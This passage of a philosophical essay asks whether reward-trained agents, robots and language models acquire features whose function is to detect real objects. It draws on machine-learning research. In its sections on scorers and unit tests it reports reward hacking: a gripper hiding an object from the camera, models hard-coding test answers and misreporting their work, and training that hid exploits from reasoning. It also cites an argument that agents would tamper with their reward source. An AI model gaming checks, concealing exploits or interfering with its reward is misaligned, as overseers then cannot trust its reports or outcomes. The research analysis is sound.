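The memory doesn't preserve the agent's movement readings evenly. Wijmans and colleagues trained another network to work out from the memory where the agent had been, and it made larger errors about detours than about the rest of the journey. So although the memory is a function of the movement readings, the view that it only represents a long series of them doesn't explain why it preserves detours less accurately. Training could explain this if it shaped the memory to help agents get through houses, since a dead end is of little use to an agent that has already left it.

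The reward doesn't depend on walls as directly as the block robot's reward depends on blocks. Whether an agent has arrived depends on its position, which its sensor reports. If the walls had been elsewhere but every sensor reading had been the same, the agent would still have arrived. The walls affected training by determining where the agent ended up after each action. Millikan and Papineau would probably accept this indirect influence as enough, because turning towards a remembered doorway gets the agent to its goal only if there is a doorway. The objection that a doorway in a simulator is not a doorway is a separate problem.

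Rewarding an agent for outcomes does not always teach it to detect its surroundings. Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house, with coordinates that stayed the same from trial to trial. It memorised the shortest paths, so it succeeded every time in that house and never in a new one. Using reward instead of imitation made no difference here, because the agent could succeed in training without detecting the layout, as the LIBERO policies could when objects were always in the same places.

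The other result is that Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence of floor plans in the memories of agents with a depth camera. They suspect that maps develop only when the task has no easier solution, and an agent that can see a wall has less need to remember it. So outcome rewards select for representing enough to act on, rather than everything that affects success, and an agent in a well-lit house may need to represent very little.

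### When must an agent have a model of its environment?

Wijmans and colleagues discovered maps by looking for them. Other researchers have tried to prove that any agent with certain abilities must contain a model of its surroundings, however it learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals. They define a world model as a good estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state will lead to a given next state. An agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that one can then work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

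√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.9, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.045 of the truth.

The method infers probabilities from the agent's choices. To estimate how likely a certain grasp is to succeed, we ask the agent to try it 100 times, and its first move must commit it either to succeeding at most k times or to succeeding more than k times. If the grasp works 90 per cent of the time, a competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 70 and "at most k" when k is 98. The value of k at which it switches therefore gives a good estimate of the probability. Richens and colleagues tested a version of this on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, contrary to the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

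The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the probabilities don't change. It also assumes that the agent observes the state in full. This last assumption is the one that matters for the distality problem, because it removes the difference between the thing and the signal. A robot that received "block" or "no block" as its input could not mistake a photograph of a block for a block.

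The theorem also requires long sequences of sub-goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals all concern the very next state, its choices need not carry any information about the probabilities. The block robot is like this, since each trial ends after one grasp. A system's past success can therefore have depended on a thing in the world without the system having to contain a world model in the theorem's sense.

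Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that don't observe the state directly and may choose at random. The result still holds, with a somewhat larger error, even if every state looks the same to the agent. After its first choice, such an agent can do no better than to move at random, which will eventually produce the required attempts, so only the first choice reflects what it knows about the environment. It can also achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent is penalized for taking too long, so it may not apply to most robots, which need to finish their tasks.

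The extension depends on defining the goals in terms of the real states. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern only observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing about the underlying world. For example, an agent that always receives the same observation has nothing to learn about what it will observe. This is very close to the difference between lifting a block and matching a caption, since what an agent must know about to succeed depends on what counts as success.

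*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers agents that succeed by betting correctly on whether a series of actions will lead to certain observations. It proves that, to do well on average, such an agent must be able to predict those observations, but it need not contain a model of the hidden states behind them, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations.

It may well need a memory, however. Suppose a blind agent receives the same reading at two junctions in different houses. Given everything that happened earlier, a left turn has a 90 per cent chance of leading to open space in one house and a 10 per cent chance in the other. An agent whose memory is the same at both junctions must bet the same way at both, so it will be right half the time on average, while the best possible agent would be right 90 per cent of the time. Its relative loss is 1 − 0.5/0.9,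 or 44 per cent. If cases like this are common, a successful agent must have memories that distinguish such histories. Nayebi adds that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. In the trials without photographs, for example, a robot can do perfectly well without telling a block from a picture of one.

Results of this kind don't require rewards from acting on the world. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider decisions that have no effect on the environment, such as classifying an image. Suppose a system makes the best possible decision after each of a very large set of changes to the process that produces its data. They prove that, in almost all such tasks, one can reconstruct from its decisions the causal relations among everything that affects its success. If the decisions are only nearly the best, the reconstruction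 is approximate. The reconstruction includes causes that the system can't observe, so a robust enough image classifier would have to contain information about unobserved causes of its images. But the theorem applies to a system that has a suitable policy for every change, as if it had information about what had changed, and the LIBERO policies that failed when somebody moved the camera fall far short of that condition.

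All these theorems concern information that one can extract from what an agent does or would do. Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model for anything in particular, such as planning. On a teleosemantic theory, it also matters how the policy came about. If a program with no history of learning or design happened to make all the right choices, the theorem would still apply to it, but on a selected-effect theory none of its states would have the function of detecting anything.

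### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Physical robots have learned from rewards for years. An early system called QT-Opt learned to grasp from more than 580,000 attempts with real objects, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). Its training history is similar to the block example, but with much more variety.

More recent work usually begins with a vision-language-action model that has already learned from demonstrations. One reason to add rewards is that an imitator's errors tend to accumulate, as *Beyond Imitation* (2026) explains. A slightly wrong movement takes the robot to a position that no demonstration covered, where its next movement is likely to be worse. If a policy has a 1 per cent chance at each step of making an error it can't recover from, it will complete a 100-step task only 37 per cent of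 the time. A robot that learns from its own attempts practises in the positions its mistakes lead to.

*VLA-RL* (2025) tested this by using rewards to further train versions of OpenVLA that had already learned LIBERO's simulated tasks from demonstrations. Their success rate was 4.5 per cent higher than with imitation alone. After 48 hours on a graphics processor, the model matched π0-FAST, which had learned from high-quality demonstrations.

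This shows that rewards can improve a robot policy, but it gives little evidence of what the policy detects. The agent trained in a single house earned its reward by following a memorised path, and a policy can do the same on LIBERO. The gain might come from smoother movements along that path.

Tests on unfamiliar cases are more relevant. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) found that researchers could train these models directly with a standard method for learning from rewards, without a further stage of imitation, but said that the effect on generalisation had not been studied enough. In early 2026, *Beyond Imitation* cited experiments in which models trained with rewards generalised better. In its own method, the robot practises in a simulator while still being trained on real demonstrations, so that it keeps working outside the simulator.

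If rewards favoured features for objects over features for familiar views, we would expect better generalisation. But a robot that acts for itself also encounters more varied situations than its demonstrators recorded, and variety alone can help a good deal, as it did when Fei and colleagues gave an imitator more varied recordings. To separate the two explanations, one could train a policy with rewards, record its successful attempts, and train a second policy to imitate them. Both policies would have learned from much the same scenes, but only the first would have learned from its failures. *Beyond Imitation* describes an existing method that is similar in some respects. Small networks learn from rewards how to adjust the movements of a fixed policy, and that policy is then trained to imitate recordings of the results, so it learns from the rewards only indirectly.

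Physical Intelligence used outcomes in a different way to train a model called π∗0.6, which it presents in *π∗0.6* (2025) as learning from experience. Alongside the policy, the company trains a value function, which estimates how well things are likely to go from a given point. Comparing this estimate with what happens after an action gives the action's advantage, which is positive if things went better than expected. The policy then receives an extra input I that indicates whether the advantage was high or low. In simplified form, its error is

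L = −log q(a | image, instruction, I).

This is an imitation error with one more condition, I. The network still learns to output actions that somebody or something took, but it also learns whether similar actions have turned out well. When the robot is working, its software sets I to "high" so that the network outputs the sort of action that went better than expected.

Suppose this robot can see, from how the image shifts, that a picture of a block is flat. During practice it grasps at such pictures half the time, losing 0.5 each time, and otherwise does nothing and earns 0. The value function learns to predict −0.25, so a grasp turns out worse than predicted and doing nothing turns out better. With I set to "high", the trained policy will leave the picture alone. If the engineers had discarded the failures, as they often do with demonstrations, the training data would not include the grasps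 at paper. Here those grasps stay in the data, marked as mistakes, and the mark depends on what the gripper closed on.

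## What if the reward is read from a camera, a judge or a program?

When a robot's gripper closes on paper, its network doesn't change until the training program receives a number that reflects the failure. That number comes from a sensor, a person, another network or test software. Saying that the block robot earned 1 for lifting a block and lost 0.5 for grasping at nothing assumes that the numbers were based on accurate reports. Without that assumption, the distality problem also applies to the reward. Training may have kept a feature because it helped the robot lift blocks, or because it helped produce a high number.

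### From the outcome to the number

Suppose a camera films each attempt and a program turns the film into a score r. Lifting a block affects the light, the light affects the film, the film affects r, and r affects the weights. The score now takes the place of the true reward in the block robot's learning rule, so for a given observation and action it screens off the block from the change in the weights:

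Pr(change | r and block lifted) = Pr(change | r).

Screening off doesn't show that a robot's functions concern only its score, just as it didn't show that vision is only about pixels. But a score differs in one respect from the light that reaches a frog's eye. The frog gets fed only if there is a fly, whereas a score of 1 changes the robot's weights by the same amount whether or not there is a block.

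*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes an advanced agent that must work out what in the world satisfies us when we send it a large reward. It may conclude that the sending of the reward was what satisfied us, and no observation can refute this. The agent would then have an incentive to interfere with the source of its own reward. The argument concerns agents that can form hypotheses about their rewards, but the training history of a much simpler robot contains the same ambiguity, because every success that changed its weights also produced a high reward.

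### A gripper between the camera and the object

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without writing a reward function for them. A person watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the agent learned from the reward model's scores. According to *B-Pref* (2021), which compares methods of this kind, the reward model gives each moment of a clip a score r̂, and the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 0 is

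exp(Σ r̂ in clip 1) / [exp(Σ r̂ in clip 0) + exp(Σ r̂ in clip 1)].

If the scores add up to 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 0, the predicted probability that the person chooses clip 1 is 7.4/10.1, or 0.73. When the person chooses clip 1, training raises its total relative to clip 0's.

People judged less than 1 per cent of the agents' interactions with their environments. In the best-known case, an agent learned to make a simulated figure do a backflip from about 900 judgements. A person made these in less than an hour, while the agent gained about 70 hours of simulated experience. So nearly all the corrections came from a network's estimate of what a person watching a film would have preferred.

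OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects from human evaluators' feedback. It learned instead to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

On a selected-effect theory, training selected the robot's movements for placing the gripper between the camera and the object, because doing so earned approval. The robot therefore did not malfunction when it did this. But it could hardly have placed the gripper there without some information about where the object was. Training on a misleading score can therefore leave a robot with features for detecting an object's position, even though the robot never learns to pick the object up.

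The block example shows how this can earn more reward. In the version with photographs, 60 per cent of trials had a real block and 10 per cent had a photograph of one. Suppose a camera gives a reward of 1 whenever the gripper appears over a block-like shape, and 0 otherwise. Hovering over every such shape earns 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 per trial on average, while lifting only the real blocks earns 0.60. The robot would earn 0.10 less by ignoring the photographs, just as a network that labelled only real blocks "a block" did worse on the captions.

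Much depends on whether the scoring camera records anything that the robot's own camera doesn't. Suppose it films the table from the side, where a flat photograph is almost invisible. The robot might then receive identical pixel values from a block and a photograph but get different scores, and training would favour any further cue that told them apart. But if the score comes from the same images the robot receives, every correction depends only on the robot's own input and actions. The robot's history then fails the strict correction test, as CLIP's did, even though the robot was moving a gripper throughout.

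### Scorers that have learned

The reward model is itself a trained network, so we can ask what its features have the function of detecting. During training, its error depended on which clip a person preferred. The theories disagree here, as they did about the robot whose supervisor checks its reports of mugs. The reward model could detect grasps on Neander's theory, but on Millikan's and Papineau's it may only match people's preferences.

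Whether the reward model has the function of detecting grasps matters less for the robot than one might expect. Suppose it does. The reward model then makes a mistake when it gives a high score to a gripper that is only hovering in front of the object. But the robot's weights change in response to that score just as they would to a correct one. The function of the robot's features therefore depends on what actually produced high scores, including the reward model's errors, and not on what the scores were supposed to mean.

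A hovering gripper could also have fooled the people who judged SayCan's attempts from videos, though Ahn and colleagues do not report that it did. A force sensor in the gripper would be harder to fool by blocking a camera, but the robot might then earn reward by squeezing the edge of the table.

### When the score is right

Even a perfectly accurate score can leave it unclear what training selected for. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles on its way to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, they always put the coin at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When they later put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level.

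The agent sometimes touched the coin on the way. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, reports that an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with random coins, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters, since it ran right past the coin rather than seeking it out.

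Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new levels but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a badly chosen reward, which an agent can satisfy without doing what its designers wanted. The hovering gripper got high scores this way, but the CoinRun agent gets low scores in the new levels, so nothing was wrong with its scoring. Its training history passes the correction test, because its reward depended on the coin, but fails the separation test, because the coin was always at the end of the level.

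The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, but the actor went through it all 114 times it got there. So the critic seems to have learned to value the wall, and the actor to move right.

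It is harder to say what the critic's state at the wall represents. The end of the level affects this state and a coin doesn't, so on Neander's theory the state represents something about the end of the level, and is correct even when no coin is there. Millikan and Papineau could say that it represents a coin within reach. In training, moving towards the wall earned points only because a coin was there, much as the kimu's climb towards red things helped them only because there were no snorf on the hill. On that reading, the critic's state is false when somebody moves the coin. The agent either has an unwanted goal or is wrong about where to find the coin, and we would expect it to run past the coin in both cases.

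When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much better at going to the coin instead of the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to reach coins anywhere in it. But Langosco and colleagues got a different result in a similar game, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. They varied the cheese's position within the upper right corner, and agents kept using location as a guide until this region was quite large.

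Varying a thing's position does not show which of its properties an agent detects. In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. When the researchers later gave the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Training had never separated the line's colour from its shape. This is the vertical problem, and both candidate properties, colour and shape, belong to something in the maze.

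### Answer keys and hints

Developers also train language models with rewards, and often use a program to score the answers. For a math question, the program can compare the model's final answer with an answer key. This avoids relying on a judge who can't see depth, but it raises the CoinRun problem, because the program checks only the final answer and not how the model reached it.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, gave a small language model simple arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each question came with another person's suggestion, which was right in a fixed proportion of cases. The model earned reward only for correct answers. To test how far it relied on suggestions after training, the researchers gave it 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the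 time followed almost every wrong one. For models trained with suggestions that were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or with none, changing the suggestion had almost no effect.

This makes sense because a model that can't do the sum will be right a quarter of the time if it guesses at random. Following suggestions that are right half the time doubles its score, while following suggestions that are right a quarter of the time is no better than guessing. The feature that picks out the suggested letter therefore passes the use test, but it detects a letter in the prompt. The reward favoured a model that didn't do the sums, even though the answer key was right about every one.

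Soubki and colleagues describe such changes with an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology. Let s measure how much of some trait an answer has, and let ω be how many times more probable the answer is after a training step than before. If each answer's trait score stays the same, the average level of the trait changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait become more probable. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers follow the suggestion, and a training step makes each of these 1.2 times as probable. The proportion then rises to 48 per cent, and the covariance is 0.08.

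They call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward doesn't explicitly target it but it spreads or declines anyway because of its association with reward. In one simulation, they included a trait that was more common among good answers but didn't affect the reward, and it spread. This is selection *of* a trait in Sober's sense, as with the heart's thumping. Following the suggestions seems different because it made the model's answers right more often, so there was probably selection *for* it, even though nobody intended that. The covariance can be the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which trait has a function.

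This also applies to features inside a network. Soubki and colleagues trained another model on arithmetic word problems and tracked 15 features. Those most active in correct answers at the start generally became more active on average, and those most active in wrong answers became less active. The researchers had frozen the layers that produced the features to keep the measurements comparable. Training therefore changed how often the model wrote text that activated the features, not what activated them. Evidently, a feature can become more active under reward without our knowing whether it helped. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which is closer to what a selected-effect theory needs because such a theory depends on why a trait spread.

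### Tests and files

For programming tasks, the reward often comes from unit tests, which run code on particular inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the test uses three lists. If its honest attempts work 70 per cent of the time, they earn 0.7 on average. If the model can read the test file, it can instead write a program that recognises the three lists and returns the stored answers, which earns 1. Like the hovering gripper, this program earns the reward without producing the intended outcome. It fails on any other list, so tests on lists that the model has never encountered would give it 0.

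Models do learn to exploit tests. In 2025, a model learned to do this after researchers gave it information about such shortcuts and trained it in coding environments that Anthropic uses in production. Tests on other models suggest that rewarding them for reasoning substantially increases how often they exploit the way a task is specified. A model may also misreport its work. *why do models task game*, which mainly analyses the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, reports that the reasoning before a misleading report often contains no planned deception, and that the model may simply write that it will now summarise what it has done. The analysis leaves open whether this reflects an intention to deceive or a habit that results in deception.

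Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains an unusually clear case of training that changed a sign without reducing what it was a sign of. As Cheng (2026) quotes it in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training also acted on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Words to do with exploiting the task, which can be read as reports of the exploits, became 61 per cent less frequent, but evidence of exploitation in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of exploits that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning its exploits about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

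Automatic scoring can also leave training unaffected by things that people would care about. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes how often an evaluator rewards an action in each situation. With human evaluators, this frequency depends on the situation. In a sandbox, a closed environment for testing or training, a program may check only whether the agent completed the task, so completing it earns the reward in every situation. Suppose the task is to free up disk space, and sometimes the only files left to delete are somebody's photographs. If the scorer measures only free space, no correction depends on whether the deleted files were photographs. Training then won't favor a feature that detects photographs unless the feature also helps with something that does affect the score.

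Files themselves are better candidates for things a language model could detect. Suppose a model has to save a file called notes.txt. It types a command, and the computer replies with a line of text, which is all the model receives. A separate program then checks the disk and gives a reward if the file is there. The reply might report success when the disk is full, or another program might delete the file after the model saves it correctly. If this happens in training, identical replies will lead to different rewards, and features that use further evidence, such as a fresh listing of the folder, will help the model succeed. The same file can also show up in several ways, in a listing, in a search or when the model opens it.

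A feature that is active when the file exists could therefore pass all four tests. The file exists separately from the model's input, because the disk keeps its contents when the model is receiving no text. The model's record of commands and replies doesn't determine those contents, whereas Othello-GPT's list of moves did determine the position on the board. The proximal signals here are the I/O messages, so rewards that depend on the state of a computer are better evidence of functions that concern something beyond the input.

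A model trained on rewards read from files doesn't necessarily detect whatever the files describe. Suppose a model earns a reward when a database lists a parcel as delivered. The database is beyond the model's input, but the parcel is further away, and a false entry earns the same reward as a true one. The database is the distal object if we are asking whether the model detects database entries, but when the question is about parcels, it is only a link in the chain between the parcel and the model.

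Systems like this may combine several models with stored memories, tools and running code. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content belongs to the underlying model, to the temporary state of the whole system, or to a loop of actions over time, and suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories. If rewards change only the model's weights, the model's features are the obvious candidates for having functions. But *Alignment by Socialization* points out that a training loop can also run many copies of a model, carry those that earn rewards into the next round and drop the rest. If each copy keeps its own notes, the loop also selects among sets of notes, which might then acquire functions without any change to the weights.

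### Taste and survival

Animals also learn from internal scores. Butlin describes a bird that learns to eat red pellets because they taste good. *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019) reports that the brain's dopamine neurons encode reward prediction errors, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the one it expected. Much the same error trains DQN. A tasty pellet with no nourishment would presumably reinforce the bird's pecking just as a nutritious one does. So if a function can't extend beyond the score that directly causes learning, animals would mostly learn to detect sources of pleasant tastes.

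The usual answer is that natural selection favoured a sense of taste that rewarded nourishing food, because birds that enjoyed worthless food would have gone hungry and left fewer offspring. Butlin notes that all real forms of learning come from natural selection or design, and so have functions themselves. The function of the bird's learning is to make it seek food, and it does this through taste. The series of scorers ends with natural selection, which acts directly on survival and doesn't need a sensor to detect that a bird has starved.

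This is too simple for some traits, because in sexual selection an animal's success depends on another animal's judgement. Soubki and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment on the long-tailed widowbird, whose breeding males have tail feathers about half a metre long. The biologist Malte Andersson lengthened some males' tails by gluing on extra feather, and these males mated more successfully, although the change had not made them healthier. Selection therefore favoured long tails because of how they looked to females, and the tail's function is to attract females, whatever else it may indicate. Natural selection can still act on the females' preference, since a female that chooses sickly males is likely to have fewer surviving young.

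A robot's scorer has no such history of survival, but its designers can play a similar part by correcting it. OpenAI did this when it added white lines to the scene because the scorer had stopped tracking grasps. A company whose robots only appear to pick things up will presumably lose customers, and *Alignment by Socialization* mentions a customer who gives the next job to the instance that completed the last one. Such selection depends on people's judgements, but it is hard to fool people for long about whether they have received the mug they wanted.

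The two cases still differ, because a bird with a defective sense of taste can starve without anybody noticing the defect, whereas designers correct only the failures they notice. People also choose what to correct, so their intentions are part of the explanation. This raises a worry about circularity for anyone who wants training alone to explain content.

### Can a function pass through the score?

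If the scorer was reliable during training, perhaps no outside correction is necessary. Suppose a sensor weighed whatever the gripper lifted and never made a mistake. On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, what matters is what the robot needed once it had begun to grasp, which was a block in the right place. Opponents can reply that the robot's features were only ever for producing a high reading, and the robot did need a working sensor, in the sense that training would not have kept the behaviour without one. But the sensor worked on every trial, with or without a block and whether or not the feature was active. It therefore resembles the oxygen and gravity that a frog needs, which nobody includes in what the frog's signal represents.

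This seems to be the right answer for a score that tracked the outcome throughout. It depends on whether a difference between the score and the outcome ever helped to explain what training kept, and not much on the number of links between the block and the weights. Such a difference mattered for the hovering gripper, because evaluators approved of attempts that failed. There was no such effect with the accurate sensor, and Cohen and colleagues' alternative, that the reward was for sending the reward, played no separate part in the training history. That alternative may still matter for how an advanced agent behaves when it can interfere with the sensor, but this concerns what the agent might learn or infer next, not what its features already have the function of detecting.

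Even a reliable scorer can pass on a function only to features that help the agent earn reward. If the coin in CoinRun is always at the end of the level during training, the agent can earn the reward by going to the end, and it may keep no features that respond to the coin.

The other possibility is that designers correct an unreliable scorer. Suppose the camera still gives 1 for any gripper over a block-like shape, but on a proportion c of trials, chosen at random, a weight sensor replaces it and gives 1 for a lifted block and −0.5 for an attempt that lifts nothing. Lifting a real block always earns 1. Hovering over a block, or reaching for a photograph, earns

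(1 − c) · 1 − c · 0.5 = 1 − 1.5c

on average. With checks on 2 per cent of trials, hovering over a block earns 0.97. A robot that can lift blocks reliably therefore does slightly better by lifting them, so even rare checks favour lifting over hovering. But reaching for a photograph also earns 0.97, compared with 0 for leaving it alone. Training will go on favouring this until the checks cover more than two thirds of the trials, or until the penalty is much larger.

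That may be why so few randomly placed coins were enough in CoinRun. An agent that goes to the coin loses no reward in the other 98 per cent of levels, where the coin is at the end anyway, so the few unusual levels can determine what it learns. Where the scorer rewards the wrong outcome, the corrections must also outweigh those rewards. A robot trained with a few checks might therefore acquire features for lifting, because lifting was rewarded more than hovering, and still have a feature whose function is to detect anything that looks like a block.

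## Can training in simulation give functions to detect real things?

A simulator is a program that stores the position of everything in a scene, calculates how things move and draws what a camera would see. The stored positions make it easy to score a robot's attempts correctly. For example, the simulator can check whether a gripper lifted a block by reading the block's height, so a gripper that only hovers in front of the block gets no reward. Simulated attempts are also cheap and can't break anything, so engineers train many robot policies in a simulator before running them on a real robot.

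The blocks in a simulator aren't real. When a policy trained in simulation first moves a real gripper towards a real block, the feature that guides the gripper might have the function of detecting virtual blocks, certain states of a computer program, or the real blocks that the programmers were trying to imitate.

### Learning what a dax is

In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020) trained an agent in a virtual room that usually held three everyday objects, such as a cup, a cushion and a teddy bear. The agent first explored the room, earning a reward of 0.1 for each object it visited. Whenever it looked directly at an object, the program gave it a sentence with a made-up name for that object, such as "This is a dax". The program then moved the agent and the objects to random places and gave an instruction, such as "Pick up a dax". The agent earned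 a reward of 1 if it lifted the right object above 25 centimetres and held it there for three time steps. If it lifted a different object, the episode ended without the reward of 1.

The program reassigned the names in each episode, so the agent could not succeed by storing them in its weights. It had to record which name went with which object and use that record after everything had moved. After a billion training steps, the best agents chose the right object 98 per cent of the time.

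Reward alone was not enough. The best agents were also trained to reduce errors in reconstructing the current image and words from their internal activity. Without this extra task, the same designs scored about 33 per cent, which is no better than chance. So although the reward depended on which object the agent lifted, the successful agents' features were partly shaped by an error that depended only on input signals.

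Hill and colleagues then tested agents without changing their weights any further. An agent trained with 20 objects did almost as well with ten new ones. In a harder test, the agent learned a name for one object and had to pick up a different object of the same unfamiliar kind. It succeeded about 55 per cent of the time, or 88 per cent if its training had included similar exercises.

In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière had little doubt that the states of Hill and colleagues' agent are about something beyond its signals. In their view, the agent clearly learned to represent virtual objects, because its success depended on the state of its virtual world. They also describe SHRDLU, a 1968 program that moved virtual blocks on request. SHRDLU's programmers specified what each word corresponded to in the scene, whereas Hill and colleagues' agent had to learn this. Goldstein and Levinstein find the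 behaviour of language models in game environments to be suggestive, but not decisive, evidence of rich plans. This evidence bears more on whether the models have beliefs and desires than on what their states detect.

The agent's history supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's judgement. The reward depended on the simulator's record of what the agent had lifted, not on the image the agent received. The agent also saw each object from several positions, and Hill and colleagues found that its success with new objects depended on retrieving several memories at once. Training therefore passes the correction and variation tests for virtual objects. It fails the correction test for real cups, because every reward would have been the same if no real cups had existed during training.

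The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that virtual objects are real digital objects, made of data in a computer. If so, a virtual cup is a state of the program, and detecting the cup is detecting that state. Others regard virtual objects as fictions. A fictional cup can't cause anything, so on their view the stored data affected the agent's images and rewards. On either view, something beyond the agent's input affected its training. The doorways that the blind agents remembered were therefore something for them to detect, even if a person could not walk through them.

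### Many images of one variable

A policy that works in a simulator may fail on a real robot because the simulator models small details inaccurately, such as the friction of a fingertip or the colour of a shadow. A common remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers randomly vary the simulator's textures, lighting, camera positions and physics during training, often over a much wider range than is found in real rooms. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it could locate real objects on a table to within about 1.5 centimetres.

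OpenAI used the method in 2018 for Dactyl, a system that controls a robot hand with five fingers. Dactyl learned in simulation to turn a block in its palm to a requested orientation. After each success it received a new request, and the attempt ended when the hand dropped the block, took too long or reached 50 successes. On the real hand, the median over ten attempts was 13 successes. A policy trained without any randomisation had a median of 0, and one trained without random physics had a median of 2. These policies received the block's position from a motion-tracking system. When a network trained on randomised simulated images estimated the position from camera images instead, the median was 11.5.

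We can write each simulated image as

image = g(x, c),

where x is the block's stored position and c is everything else that affects the image. If the simulator has ten colours for the block, ten for the table, ten for the wall and ten positions for the lamp, it can draw 10,000 images for the same x. A feature that helps the policy reach for the block has to respond to x in much the same way in all of them. This is the kind of history that Dretske's argument from many routes and Schulte's argument from constancy require, and it makes the stored position a much better candidate than any particular pattern of pixels.

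But all these routes start from a variable in a program rather than a real block. They are also less independent of one another than a snake's appearance and its rattle, because one program draws every image. If the programmers left out the faint light that a red block reflects onto a white table, no image will contain it, however many colours and lamps they include. The policy may come to rely on a relation that holds in every simulated image but in few real ones. Randomisation won't correct this, because it only varies what the programmers thought to vary.

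Training with random physics comes closer to producing the kind of creature Dretske appealed to in 1986, one that keeps learning new cues. OpenAI found that after five seconds of simulated handling, it could tell from Dactyl's memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80 per cent of cases. Nobody gave the policy the block's size, so it evidently picked this up from how the block and fingers moved. A policy like this adjusts to each block it handles, even though its weights are fixed. But during training, it learned to adjust to another variable in the simulator.

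### Seeing what was never there before

Animals raise a similar problem. A person can see the colour of a new dye even if none of their ancestors ever encountered that shade, but Neander's theory requires that selection favoured the visual system for responding to what it represents. Neander answered that some systems have the function of producing internal states whose similarities to one another match the similarities among the things they represent. A new shade between two familiar ones would then produce a state between the states that those two shades produce.

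Mendelovici and Bourget (2019), in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, object that this doesn't determine what the new states represent. They imagine a system with five states for acceleration. Selection has determined that S1 represents no acceleration, S2 up to 1 metre per second squared, and S5 more than 5, but S3 and S4 have never occurred. S3 might represent accelerations from 1 to 3 and S4 from 3 to 5, or S3 might represent 1 to 2 and S4 2 to 5. Neander allows internal states to distort the differences between the things they represent, so both assignments are compatible with the history of selection.

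The philosopher Fabian Hundertmark also rejects Neander's answer, along with another, inspired by Millikan, that appeals to simplicity. He instead identifies functions with the manifestations of dispositions that made a difference to evolutionary success. Suppose the acceleration sensor is a weight on a spring that stretches by 1 millimetre for each metre per second squared, and S3 occurs when the spring has stretched by 1 to 3 millimetres. If selection favoured the sensor because its spring stretches in proportion to acceleration, that disposition determines that S3 represents accelerations from 1 to 3 metres per second squared, even if S3 has never occurred.

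Hundertmark's repair works well for new things inside a simulator. If training kept a feature because it was disposed to respond to virtual blocks of any colour, the feature can represent a virtual block in a colour that the simulator never drew. The repair is harder to extend to real blocks, because they reach the network through a camera that played no part in its training, whereas a new shade reaches the eye as the old ones did, through the lens and retina.

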